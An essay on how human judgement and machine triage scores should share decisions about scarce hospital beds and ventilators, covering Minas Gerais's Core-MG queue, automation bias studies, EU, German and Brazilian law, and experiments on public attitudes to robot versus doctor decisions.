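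The deputy health secretary, Poliana Lopes, replied that staff could register patients without documents and promised to look into the reports. She also conceded that staff with only secondary-level qualifications had at times done work related to regulation, though she said this was not the department's current model. If such staff made decisions about patients, the assurance that doctors reassess each request was not always true.

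The state's evidence that the system works is hard to assess. The state reports 36% fewer deaths in the first month than in the same period a year earlier, but prosecutors told the hearing that they could not get some figures, including how many patients had died while waiting for a bed. Agência Minas' *Governo de Minas destaca avanços e recorde de investimentos na saúde pública* reports that the average time in the regulation queue fell from 2 hours 45 minutes to 1 hour 30, while daily requests rose from about 2,500 to 4,500. If the original 2,500 still waited 2 hours 45 minutes and staff dealt with the additional 2,000 instantly, the average would drop to 1 hour 32. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows why we can't tell from the average alone whether patients like Molina now wait less.

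The department was still recruiting in August. A notice from SES-MG (2026), dated the 17th, advertised 55 posts for on-call doctors at the Core centre in Belo Horizonte.

People also died waiting under the old system. In October 2022, a woman with acute leukaemia arrived at an urgent care unit in Juiz de Fora that could not treat her. A judge overruled the queue and ordered the state and the city to find her a hospital bed within 24 hours. They did not, and she died in the unit on 6 November. *Mulher morre esperando leito em UPA de JF e TJMG determina indenização* (2026) reports that the state's appeal court has upheld the finding of liability, with 35,000 reais for each of her four children. The court rejected the shortage of beds as an excuse. The state and the city can still appeal.

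### What a bedside doctor can see

A score uses only what somebody has entered. Suppose a disease is slowly weakening a patient's breathing muscles. Her oxygen readings may stay normal until shortly before she stops breathing, so a score based on them would rank her too low. Dr Hale, at her bedside, notices that she can no longer cough properly or lift her head. (Nobody has shown that this happened to Molina.) Hale may also know that a reading is wrong because the sensor slipped, or that her small hospital has nobody who can replace a breathing tube at night.

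A regulating doctor in Belo Horizonte sees none of this unless Hale writes it down. If the family's account is right, Hale would know why the score was wrong but could not change it. Someone far away perhaps could, but had no reason to. Hale needs a way to report what the form leaves out, and someone with authority over the ranking has to read and answer her report. Adding supervising doctors would not solve this problem.

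Discretion also has drawbacks. Mao, Liu and colleagues interviewed 18 emergency nurses in Shanghai for *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* (2026). The 10 who had used AI triage thought that standard scoring reduced the differences between experienced and inexperienced staff, and the bias that comes from tiredness. In the same interviews, nurses complained that they did not know the logic behind the machine's results. Without it, a nurse who disagrees with a score can't tell whether the score leaves something out or reflects something she missed.

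### When to make an exception

An exception is easiest to defend when it serves the purpose of the rule. If the score is meant to put the sickest patients first, a patient's failing muscles are a reason to correct the score, and Hale should want the same correction for any stranger with the same signs. The woman with her own ventilator needs a different kind of exception, because her score may be accurate.

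An outsider can hardly tell favouritism from clinical judgement, because a doctor who raises a colleague's brother to 10 will also say that he looked worse than his numbers. Even an honest doctor may favour her own patients, since she sees them suffer and never meets the ones in other hospitals. If every doctor can raise a score, the beds will go to the patients whose doctors push hardest, and soon so many patients will have a 10 that the score will do little to separate them. New York and Pittsburgh kept the treating doctor out of triage partly because of this conflict of interest.

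A hospital system can let the treating doctor request an exception without letting her grant it. Suppose that among 1,000 patients, the score misses something serious about 20. Their doctors request a higher score for 15 of them, and other doctors request one for 60 patients who don't need it. If the system grants every request, only 15 of the 75 exceptions (20%) are justified. If a second doctor with no tie to the patients approves 14 of the 15 good requests and 6 of the other 60, then 14 of the 20 exceptions (70%) are justified. This review wrongly denies one patient, but it cuts the number of unjustified exceptions from 60 to 6. Reviewers of American liver transplants do similar work when they decide whether a patient should get an exception score.

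The second doctor should write down her reasons for both refusals and approvals. If the same reason keeps coming up, the people who maintain the rule can add it to the form so that later patients won't need an exception.

Going to court is a poor substitute. A judge hears from the patient who sues but not from the patient who would otherwise get the bed. Molina's family included a lawyer, but many families don't have one. Juiz de Fora's health secretary complained of many such lawsuits, which suggests people were already using the courts to get around the queue.

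### Three ways to share the decision

The power to overrule a machine depends heavily on what happens when nobody uses it.

| Arrangement | If no human acts | How a human changes the result | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | No decision takes effect | By choosing differently | The human copies the advice |
| The machine decides unless stopped | The machine's choice takes effect | By noticing the problem in time | Silence counts as agreement |
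| The machine decides | The machine's choice takes effect | By challenging it afterwards | The bed has already gone |

Nine emergency departments in Shanghai use the first arrangement, which Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*. The system takes a patient's vital signs from the hospital's records, analyses the complaint and recommends one of four levels of urgency. The nurse can accept, question or override the recommendation and remains responsible for the decision.

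Core-MG also belongs in the first row if regulating doctors really reassess each request. The family's account would put it in the second or third. The number of doctors doesn't show which is right. If 50 of the 200 were on duty at any time, they would have about 16 minutes for each of 4,500 daily requests, which seems enough for a real review, but they also have to find beds and recheck waiting patients. The machine decides in practice if doctors almost never change its first classification, so a better test would be how often they change it and whether patients do better when they do.

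In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, the philosopher Longo (2026) writes about drone swarms in disaster response. He says that as organisations turn their oversight duties into prompts on a screen, operators may keep formal responsibility but lose the practical means to interrupt or disagree. A triage officer is in this position if they have to explain every refusal to confirm the machine's decision but never have to explain confirming it.

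Overruling the machine makes decisions more accurate only if the human is right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it. Suppose a machine chooses between two patients 1,000 times and is wrong 50 times. An officer overrules it 40 times. If the machine was wrong in 25 of those cases, she corrects 25 errors and adds 15, so the total falls to 40. If it was wrong in only 15, she corrects 15 and adds 25, so the total rises to 60. A hospital can follow up its overrides to find out whether they reduce errors. It should also check how serious the errors are, since preventing one death may be worth several needless transfers.

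The best arrangement also depends on whether staff can undo a mistake. A machine could reasonably set the order of a queue that moves every hour, with a nurse free to change it. Staff should have to agree explicitly before a ventilator is withdrawn, because nobody can correct that decision once the patient has died.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. People with it miss problems because the machine gave no warning, or follow the machine's advice despite contrary evidence in front of them. A doctor with this bias may fail to overrule a machine when she should, even if she has full authority to do so.

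Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured the effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. Even they followed bad advice often enough to make them a weak safeguard. A doctor who allocates beds from a distance has less evidence of her own for overruling a score than these radiologists, who had the scans in front of them.

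Karel van den Bosch and his colleagues, led by van der Waa, studied the problem in triage in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021). They had healthcare professionals work with a software agent in a simulated emergency. The participants had little time and too few resources to follow every medical guideline, so they had to make moral choices. The researchers compared three team designs that gave the agent different amounts of autonomy. In all three, the agent could explain its reasoning.

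Participants felt in control of the team's moral choices when they saw the consequences quickly, but felt less control and responsibility when the consequences came much later. They made little use of the explanations during the task, although they called them useful afterwards. The researchers suggest that this was because of time pressure or too much trust in the agent. The study was exploratory and relied heavily on what participants felt, so it doesn't establish which design saves more patients. But it gives a reason to doubt that an explanation on the screen will stop a hurried doctor from following a bad recommendation.

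Staff may also stay silent because they fear the consequences of disagreeing. Jiang and colleagues surveyed 162 of the 196 eligible triage nurses in the Shanghai hospitals. Nurses who felt they could question or override the system without being blamed viewed it more favourably (a standardised coefficient of 0.40, where 0 would mean no association). So did nurses who found its reasons understandable (0.39). The survey measured attitudes at a single time and did not count overrides, so it can't show that nurses who feel safer disagreeing catch more errors. But a hospital that wants its staff to overrule the machine when necessary should not punish them for an override that turns out badly.

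To keep human judgement independent, hospitals can also have the doctor record her own ranking before she sees the machine's, at least in a sample of cases. They can also slip in test cases with known errors and count how many she catches. Both take time, which is scarce in an emergency, so they fit better into training and regular audits.

### What the law requires

Some laws give patients the right to have a person review an automated decision. A moral right to a human decision is separate and more doubtful. A law can require human involvement for other reasons, such as accuracy, a fair appeal, or the value of having a human decide for its own sake.

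The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" among its high-risk uses of AI. Under Article 14, developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Affected people can ask for an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions about them.

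The Act does not require a human to make each triage decision. A machine that decides unless stopped could comply, as long as a competent person could really stop it. Article 14 mainly aims to prevent harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it mostly protects accuracy. The Act covers only AI, which it defines as software that infers how to produce its outputs. A program that only adds up Pittsburgh's points according to rules people wrote would probably fall outside the Act, even though a doctor might find it just as hard to overrule.

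The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's list, including triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone an intensive care bed would surely count as significant. The right has exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, and the conditions are stricter for health data. If the decision is based on consent or a contract, the person can still demand human intervention, state her view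 and contest the decision.

A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a doctor signs it. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates people's credit scores for banks. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it in deciding whether to lend. By analogy, a triage score could be an automated decision if doctors nearly always followed it. Article 22 therefore protects the right to appeal and, to some extent, the right to have a human decide, but an appeal is of limited use to an unconscious patient whose ventilator has gone to someone else.

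Germany came closest to requiring human deciders. In December 2021, its Constitutional Court ruled that lawmakers had failed to protect disabled people from discrimination if intensive care ran short in a pandemic. Parliament responded in 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. The section allowed doctors to allocate scarce intensive care only by patients' current, short-term chance of survival, and banned taking treatment from a patient who was already receiving it. Two specialists with several years' experience in intensive care had to assess the patients independently and agree. If they disagreed, a third joined them and the majority decided. When a patient had a disability, the specialists also had to consider the opinion of someone with relevant expertise, unless there was no time.

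A machine could not lawfully have made that decision. But the procedure was meant to prevent error and discrimination, and parliament was not choosing between doctors and machines.

In a ruling published in November 2025, the Constitutional Court declared the main triage rules void after doctors challenged them. It held that the rules interfered with doctors' occupational freedom, which includes deciding whether and how to treat a patient within their professional responsibility. It also held that the power to pass such rules belongs to the German states, not the federal parliament, because the rules dealt with the consequences of a pandemic and did not help to contain it. The ruling protects the doctor's right to decide, but a patient could not use that right to insist on a human decision-maker. A law that forced doctors to follow a machine's ranking would presumably interfere with the same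 freedom, though the court did not consider such a law.

Brazil's data protection law is weaker on this point. Article 20 lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing. The original 2018 text required a natural person to do the review, but a 2019 amendment removed that requirement, so another machine could in principle do it.

| Legal rule | Accuracy | Appeal | A human decider as such |
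|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, triage duties (from December 2027) | Yes, the main aim | Limited to explanation and complaint | No, but a human must be able to intervene |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Indirectly | Yes | Partly, with exceptions |
| German triage statute (void since 2025) | Yes, through two independent specialists | No | Yes in effect, though for other reasons |
| Brazilian data protection law, Article 20 | Indirectly | Yes, on request | No |

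The German procedure would have helped a patient in Molina's position most, because two doctors would have had to assess her before anyone refused her a bed. Under Article 20, her family would first have to show that no doctor had taken part in the decision. The state says doctors reassess every request, so the family would need Core-MG's records to find out whether a doctor had reassessed hers.

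## How people judge the same decision by a doctor and by a machine

The laws on triage software largely leave open whether a machine may decide. Psychologists have studied what the public thinks, in experiments that come close to a matched pair. Some participants read a story in which a human makes a hard decision, others read the same story with a machine deciding, and the researchers compare their judgements. If the two groups judge the same decision differently, there is a judgement asymmetry.

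In 2025, Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues reported eight experiments on decisions about dying patients, with 5,837 participants in all, in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*. Earlier experiments had used stories about trolleys, drones, rescues at sea and surgery.

### Robots that sacrifice one to save many

Malle and colleagues (2015) used a version of the trolley problem, a puzzle in which someone can sacrifice one person to save a larger group. Participants expected robots, more than humans, to make the sacrifice, and blamed robots more than humans for not making it. Laakasuo and colleagues add that participants blamed the robot about equally whichever choice it made, but blamed the human more for sacrificing someone than for doing nothing. Robots therefore received more blame than humans for inaction largely because participants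 were lenient with a human who did nothing.

The asymmetry can also favour the machine. In a later experiment by Malle's group, a human pilot or an AI drone received an order to launch a missile that could harm bystanders. People blamed the pilot more than the drone for disobeying.

Later work confirms that people expect machines to count lives, but they don't necessarily want them to. In four studies with 2,604 participants, reported in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett found that people expected AI advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones and distrusted utilitarian advisers. Sundvall and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Laakasuo and colleagues, tested a rescue much like the one in *I, Robot*. After a boating accident, a rescuer saves the two people who caused it and leaves an innocent fisherman in freezing water. People approved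 of this choice less when a robot made it than when a human lifeguard did. Spooner would have agreed with them, although in his case the robot chose by the odds and nobody in the water was to blame.

### Who should decide about Jason's surgery?

In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray asked whether machines should make such decisions at all. In one of their stories, a car has hit a child called Jason, who will probably be paralysed. An operation could repair his spinal cord but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents in time. Either Dr Jones or a computer called HealthComp decides to operate.

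When Jason died, readers rated the acceptability of Dr Jones making the decision at 2.81 on a scale from 1 to 5, and of HealthComp making it at 1.91. When a different group read that he had recovered, the ratings were 3.43 and 2.71. A good outcome raised both ratings but left most of the gap between them. The story in which he died compared the two unfairly, because it described the doctor as compassionate and the computer as totally lacking in compassion. The story in which he recovered left this out, so it is better evidence.

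Bigman and Gray trace the aversion partly to beliefs about minds. Readers thought HealthComp much less able than Dr Jones to think and plan, and almost unable to feel. These ratings statistically accounted for much of the gap, though in the story with the good outcome only the ratings of thinking and planning did. This is a correlation, so people who already disliked the computer's role may have rated its mind lower for that reason. Giving HealthComp an expressive voice and having it claim to have emotions did not make it significantly more acceptable (2.43 against 2.29).

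A better record helped the computer, HealthComp, only when participants could compare it with a doctor. When HealthComp and Dr Jones both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose HealthComp. When HealthComp's rate was 95% and Dr Jones's was still 75%, 72% chose HealthComp. When each participant read about only one decider, a 95% success rate made no significant difference, and the expert computer scored slightly lower than the average doctor (2.63 against 2.94, just short of statistical significance).

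### Switching off Andy's ventilator

Laakasuo and colleagues asked about the decision itself, which brings their experiments closer to the parity claim. In their main story, set in 2051, a man called Andy has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident. A doctor or a robot concludes that he will most likely never regain consciousness, and then either switches off his ventilator or keeps it running. Readers rated their approval from 1 to 7, using statements such as "It is morally wrong to carry out such a decision".

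English-speaking readers approved of switching off the ventilator 0.76 points more when the doctor did it than when the robot did. When the ventilator stayed on, approval did not differ significantly between the two. Czech readers showed the same pattern. Both groups generally preferred switching the ventilator off, so the robot received less approval than the doctor for the more popular choice.

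The researchers then split the work between an adviser and a decider. Finnish and English-speaking readers approved most when a senior doctor advised a junior one, and least when an AI advised a robot. In a further experiment with 1,154 people that included every combination, an AI in either role reduced approval of switching off the ventilator. Participants found keeping it on equally acceptable whoever advised or decided.

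This limits an encouraging result from Bigman and Gray. When they asked 100 people to choose who should decide about Jason's surgery, 64 chose Dr Jones with advice from HealthComp, 32 chose Dr Jones alone and 4 chose HealthComp. The two findings are compatible because Dr Jones's alternative to a machine's advice was no advice, while the junior doctor's was advice from a senior colleague. People may prefer a machine's advice to none and still like it less than a second human opinion. A hospital therefore can't assume that the asymmetry will disappear if it limits its software to decision support.

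| Participants | Decision | Extra approval for humans, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 628, in English | A doctor or a robot switches off the ventilator | 0.76 (0.48 to 1.04) |
| 301, in Czech | A doctor or a robot switches off the ventilator | 0.52 (0.14 to 0.90) |
| 285, in Finnish | Two doctors, or a team that includes an AI, switch it off | 0.57 (0.21 to 0.94) |
| 401, in English | Two doctors, or a team that includes an AI, switch it off | 0.77 (0.45 to 1.08) |
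| Part of a group of 830 | A doctor or a robot removes a respirator because the patient asks | 0.29 (−0.11 to 0.70) |
| Part of a group of 1,089 | A highly competent doctor or robot switches off the ventilator | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) |
| Part of a group of 1,089 | A highly competent doctor or robot keeps the ventilator on | 0.47 (0.24 to 0.71) |

Laakasuo and colleagues pooled their experiments and found that approval of a decision to end life was 0.24 standard deviations above average when only humans took part, and 0.08 below average when an AI did. If the ratings follow a bell curve, this gap of 0.32 means that a randomly chosen person who judged humans would be more approving than a randomly chosen person who judged a machine about 59% of the time. The asymmetry is real in these data, but many people who read about the robot were more approving than many who read about the doctor.

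The researchers registered their plans in advance, but none of their hypotheses held consistently, and they call the whole series exploratory. Andy's case is not triage because nobody else is waiting for his ventilator, so the experiments do not show what people would think if switching it off saved another patient.

### When the patient asks to die

In one experiment, the patient is conscious, terminally ill and suffocating, and repeatedly asks for the suffering to end. The doctor or robot responds by withholding a respirator, removing one, giving pain relief that also causes death, or sedating the patient so deeply that death follows.

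The paper's abstract reports that the asymmetry disappeared for active euthanasia, a term it uses for both a lethal injection and removing a respirator at the patient's demand. In the detailed results, however, the gap was too small to be statistically significant only when the doctor or robot removed a respirator. In the other three cases, including the lethal sedation, people approved of the human more than the robot by over 0.4 points.

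All four patients had asked to die, so the request alone cannot explain why one case had a different result. The evidence for no gap in that case is weak, because its confidence interval (−0.11 to 0.70) includes 0.43, the average gap across all four cases. A larger experiment might well find that people mind the robot in that case too.

Experiments on forced medication suggest more clearly that a patient's wishes matter. In a 2023 study by some of the same researchers, a nurse either forcibly medicated an unwilling patient or respected the refusal. People approved of both choices about equally when the nurse was human, but when the nurse was a robot, they accepted only the choice to respect the refusal. In triage, this might matter most when a ventilator would be taken from a patient who wants to keep it and given to someone else.

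### Competence, accuracy and explanation

People who doubt a robot's competence have a good reason to treat Andy's two possible outcomes differently. If the prognosis is wrong, switching off the ventilator kills someone who might have woken, while keeping it on leaves time to correct the mistake. Suppose readers believe that a doctor would be wrong about 2 of 100 such patients and a robot about 10. Switching off all 100 ventilators would then kill 2 patients who might have recovered if the doctor decided, and 10 if the robot did. These readers would disapprove more of the robot than of the doctor, but only when it switched the ventilators off, even if they had no objection to a machine as such.

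Laakasuo and colleagues tested whether doubts about competence lead people to judge doctors and robots differently. They described the doctor or robot either as precise and praised by colleagues or as constantly making mistakes. When both were highly competent, the gap between judgments of the doctor and the robot for switching off the ventilator fell to 0.15 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is the best evidence that doubts about competence cause the gap.

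But the same readers now approved of the robot 0.47 points less than the doctor when the decision was to keep the ventilator on. Fear of a fatal mistake cannot explain that, since keeping Andy alive is the cautious choice. Averaged over both decisions, approval was still about 0.3 points higher for the competent doctor than for the competent robot. The doctor's overall advantage was not significantly smaller when both were competent than when both were incompetent.

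The last experiment tested the effect of explainability. All 1,097 participants read about a competent AI that switched off the ventilator. In some versions, the AI used a method it could explain, such as a decision tree, and in others it used one it could not, such as a deep neural network. Its past accuracy varied at random between 77% and 97%. Explainability raised approval by 0.21 points, and Laakasuo and colleagues estimate that an extra 12 percentage points of accuracy would make up for the lack of it.

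That effect is small and accounts for less than 1% of the variation in people's ratings. The experiment also included no human doctor, so it can't show that poor explanations cause the asymmetry. A doctor who could not explain his decision might have lost just as much approval.

### Ventilators and vaccines in short supply

Two studies come closer to triage because they include decisions about resources that not every patient can have. *Medical AI and human dignity* (Formosa, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) used five stories about patients, some about a diagnosis, such as skin cancer, and others about allocating a scarce resource, such as ventilators. Either a human or an AI made the decision, and the result was either good or bad for the patient.

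Participants consistently considered humans appropriate deciders and found decisions by AI dehumanising, so philosophers who object to machines on grounds of dignity have some public support. But when participants rated how respectfully the patient was treated, the decider mattered more for a diagnosis and the outcome mattered more for an allocation. A patient like B may feel badly treated mainly because she did not get the ventilator. If so, having a human decide would do less to make the refusal feel respectful than critics of machines might hope.

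Lünich and Kieslich (2021), in *Using automated decision-making (ADM) to allocate COVID-19 vaccinations*, surveyed 1,602 people in Germany in spring 2021, when vaccine was still scarce. Each read that a computer system or Germany's vaccination commission had decided to vaccinate either teachers or prisoners first. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated the idea of early vaccination at 4.31 for teachers and 2.09 for prisoners. On a similar scale, they rated the legitimacy of a plan 0.66 points lower when it put prisoners first than when it put teachers first.

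People who trusted the decider, whether computer or commission, did not mind an unpopular plan any less, though the researchers had expected them to. The researchers do not report whether people found the computer's plans less legitimate overall, so the study neither confirms nor contradicts the asymmetry. Respondents were undecided about whether computers were in general a good way to distribute vaccine, with an average of 2.88 out of 5.

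### Can public opinion show a moral difference?

Philosophers often treat intuitions about particular cases as evidence, as many do when they cite the organ-harvesting case against simple utilitarianism. An opponent of the parity claim can argue in the same way:

1. People judge the same decision to be worse when a machine makes it.
2. They do so even when the machine is as competent as the human and the outcome is the same.
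3. The best explanation is that they notice a morally relevant difference, such as the machine's inability to understand what a death means.
4. So there is probably such a difference.

Several results support this argument. Readers still preferred Dr Jones to decide when Jason recovered, and 93% chose him when he and HealthComp had equal records. People approved less of a highly competent robot even when it kept Andy alive. The asymmetry appeared in three languages. Participants also doubted that the machine could think and feel, which is close to the objection Purves and Sparrow reached after much more reflection.

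The competence explanation is an objection to step 2. Readers may not believe a sentence in a story that says a robot is as good as a doctor, and if they don't, they are not comparing two equally good decision-makers. The 93% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because someone forced to choose between two equal records will choose the doctor every time even if they prefer him only slightly. Most participants switched to HealthComp once it would succeed in 20 more cases out of 100, so they valued having a human decide less than those 20 successes. The 28% who stayed with Dr Jones either valued a human decision very highly or did not believe the figures.

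Step 3 also has a problem. If a machine should not decide about Andy because it cannot grasp what his life is worth, it should not decide to keep him alive either. Yet in the first experiments people minded only when it switched off the ventilator. This would make sense if only ending a life required a decider who understands what is at stake, but in the later experiment people minded when the competent robot kept the ventilator on. Neither the moral explanation nor the one about competence predicts the whole pattern, and Laakasuo and colleagues say that no existing theory does.

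Even a stable intuition can respond to something irrelevant. In earlier work by Laakasuo, people's moral judgements of a robot's decision depended partly on how uncanny the robot looked, but the appearance of a robot or a triage officer has no bearing on whether it was right to refuse a patient. The German vaccine survey gives another reason for caution, because respondents strongly opposed vaccinating prisoners early even though prisoners were at high risk of catching the virus. If public disapproval were enough to show that a machine's decision is wrong, it would also show that vaccinating them early is wrong.

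In most of these experiments, people read about either the human or the machine, so nobody had to say that two identical decisions differed morally. A better test would show each participant both the doctor and the robot with the same record, then ask whether one acted worse and why. Researchers could then point out any reason that applied to both and see who changed their mind. If people still judged the two differently, that would be much stronger evidence against parity, especially if they agreed on the reason. The present results give philosophers cause to look for a morally relevant difference, but they don't identify one.

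### If distrust keeps patients away

People's aversion to machines might matter even if it is mistaken. Bigman and Gray point out that even misplaced aversions, such as that to vaccines, influence behaviour and policy. A hospital director could believe that a robot would treat B as fairly as Dr Hale would and still keep Hale, because some patients would avoid a hospital where a robot decides. New York's Task Force also gave weight to distrust of hospitals when it rejected first come, first served.

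Whether this is a good reason depends on how many people would die because they avoided the hospital, compared with how many machine triage would save. Suppose it would prevent 10 deaths a year among 10,000 emergency patients. If 200 people stayed at home because of it, and 5% of them died of something the hospital could have treated, those 10 deaths would cancel out the benefit. If 20 stayed at home, one would die, and machine triage would still prevent nine deaths overall.

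Nobody can estimate these numbers from the experiments, which measured opinions about invented cases. A region could find out by introducing machine triage at its hospitals in random order and telling the public where it was in use. Researchers would then compare how soon people with chest pain arrived, how many left before treatment and how many died at home. They would have to follow the hospitals long enough to see whether avoidance faded as people got used to the machine. They should also test whether a human supervisor or a clear explanation reassured people with fewer drawbacks than giving up the machine.

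Avoidance is more likely in some settings than in others. A patient who arrives unconscious by ambulance cannot go elsewhere, but someone with mild pain can decide to wait, and a healthy person can decide not to register as an organ donor.

Researchers would also have to separate distrust of machines from anger at a bad rule. Lünich and Kieslich describe two vaccine algorithms that provoked complaints. At Stanford's medical centre in December 2020, an algorithm selected only a few front-line doctors for the first doses, and junior doctors protested. In Bavaria, a program ranked people by age but gave everyone under 80 in the risk group a random number between 80 and 100, so an 80-year-old ranked behind nearly all of them. People had good reason to object to both results, and would have had the same reason if a human official had produced the lists.

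A hospital can do wrong by giving in to patients' distrust. If patients avoided a hospital because its triage officer belonged to an ethnic minority, removing her would wrong her, no matter how many patients came back. A robot has no such claim to the job, so the hospital is freer to replace it. But if the robot was more accurate, replacing it would lead to the deaths of some patients who would otherwise have lived, so the director would need better evidence that patients were staying away than a difference of less than a point on a seven-point scale.
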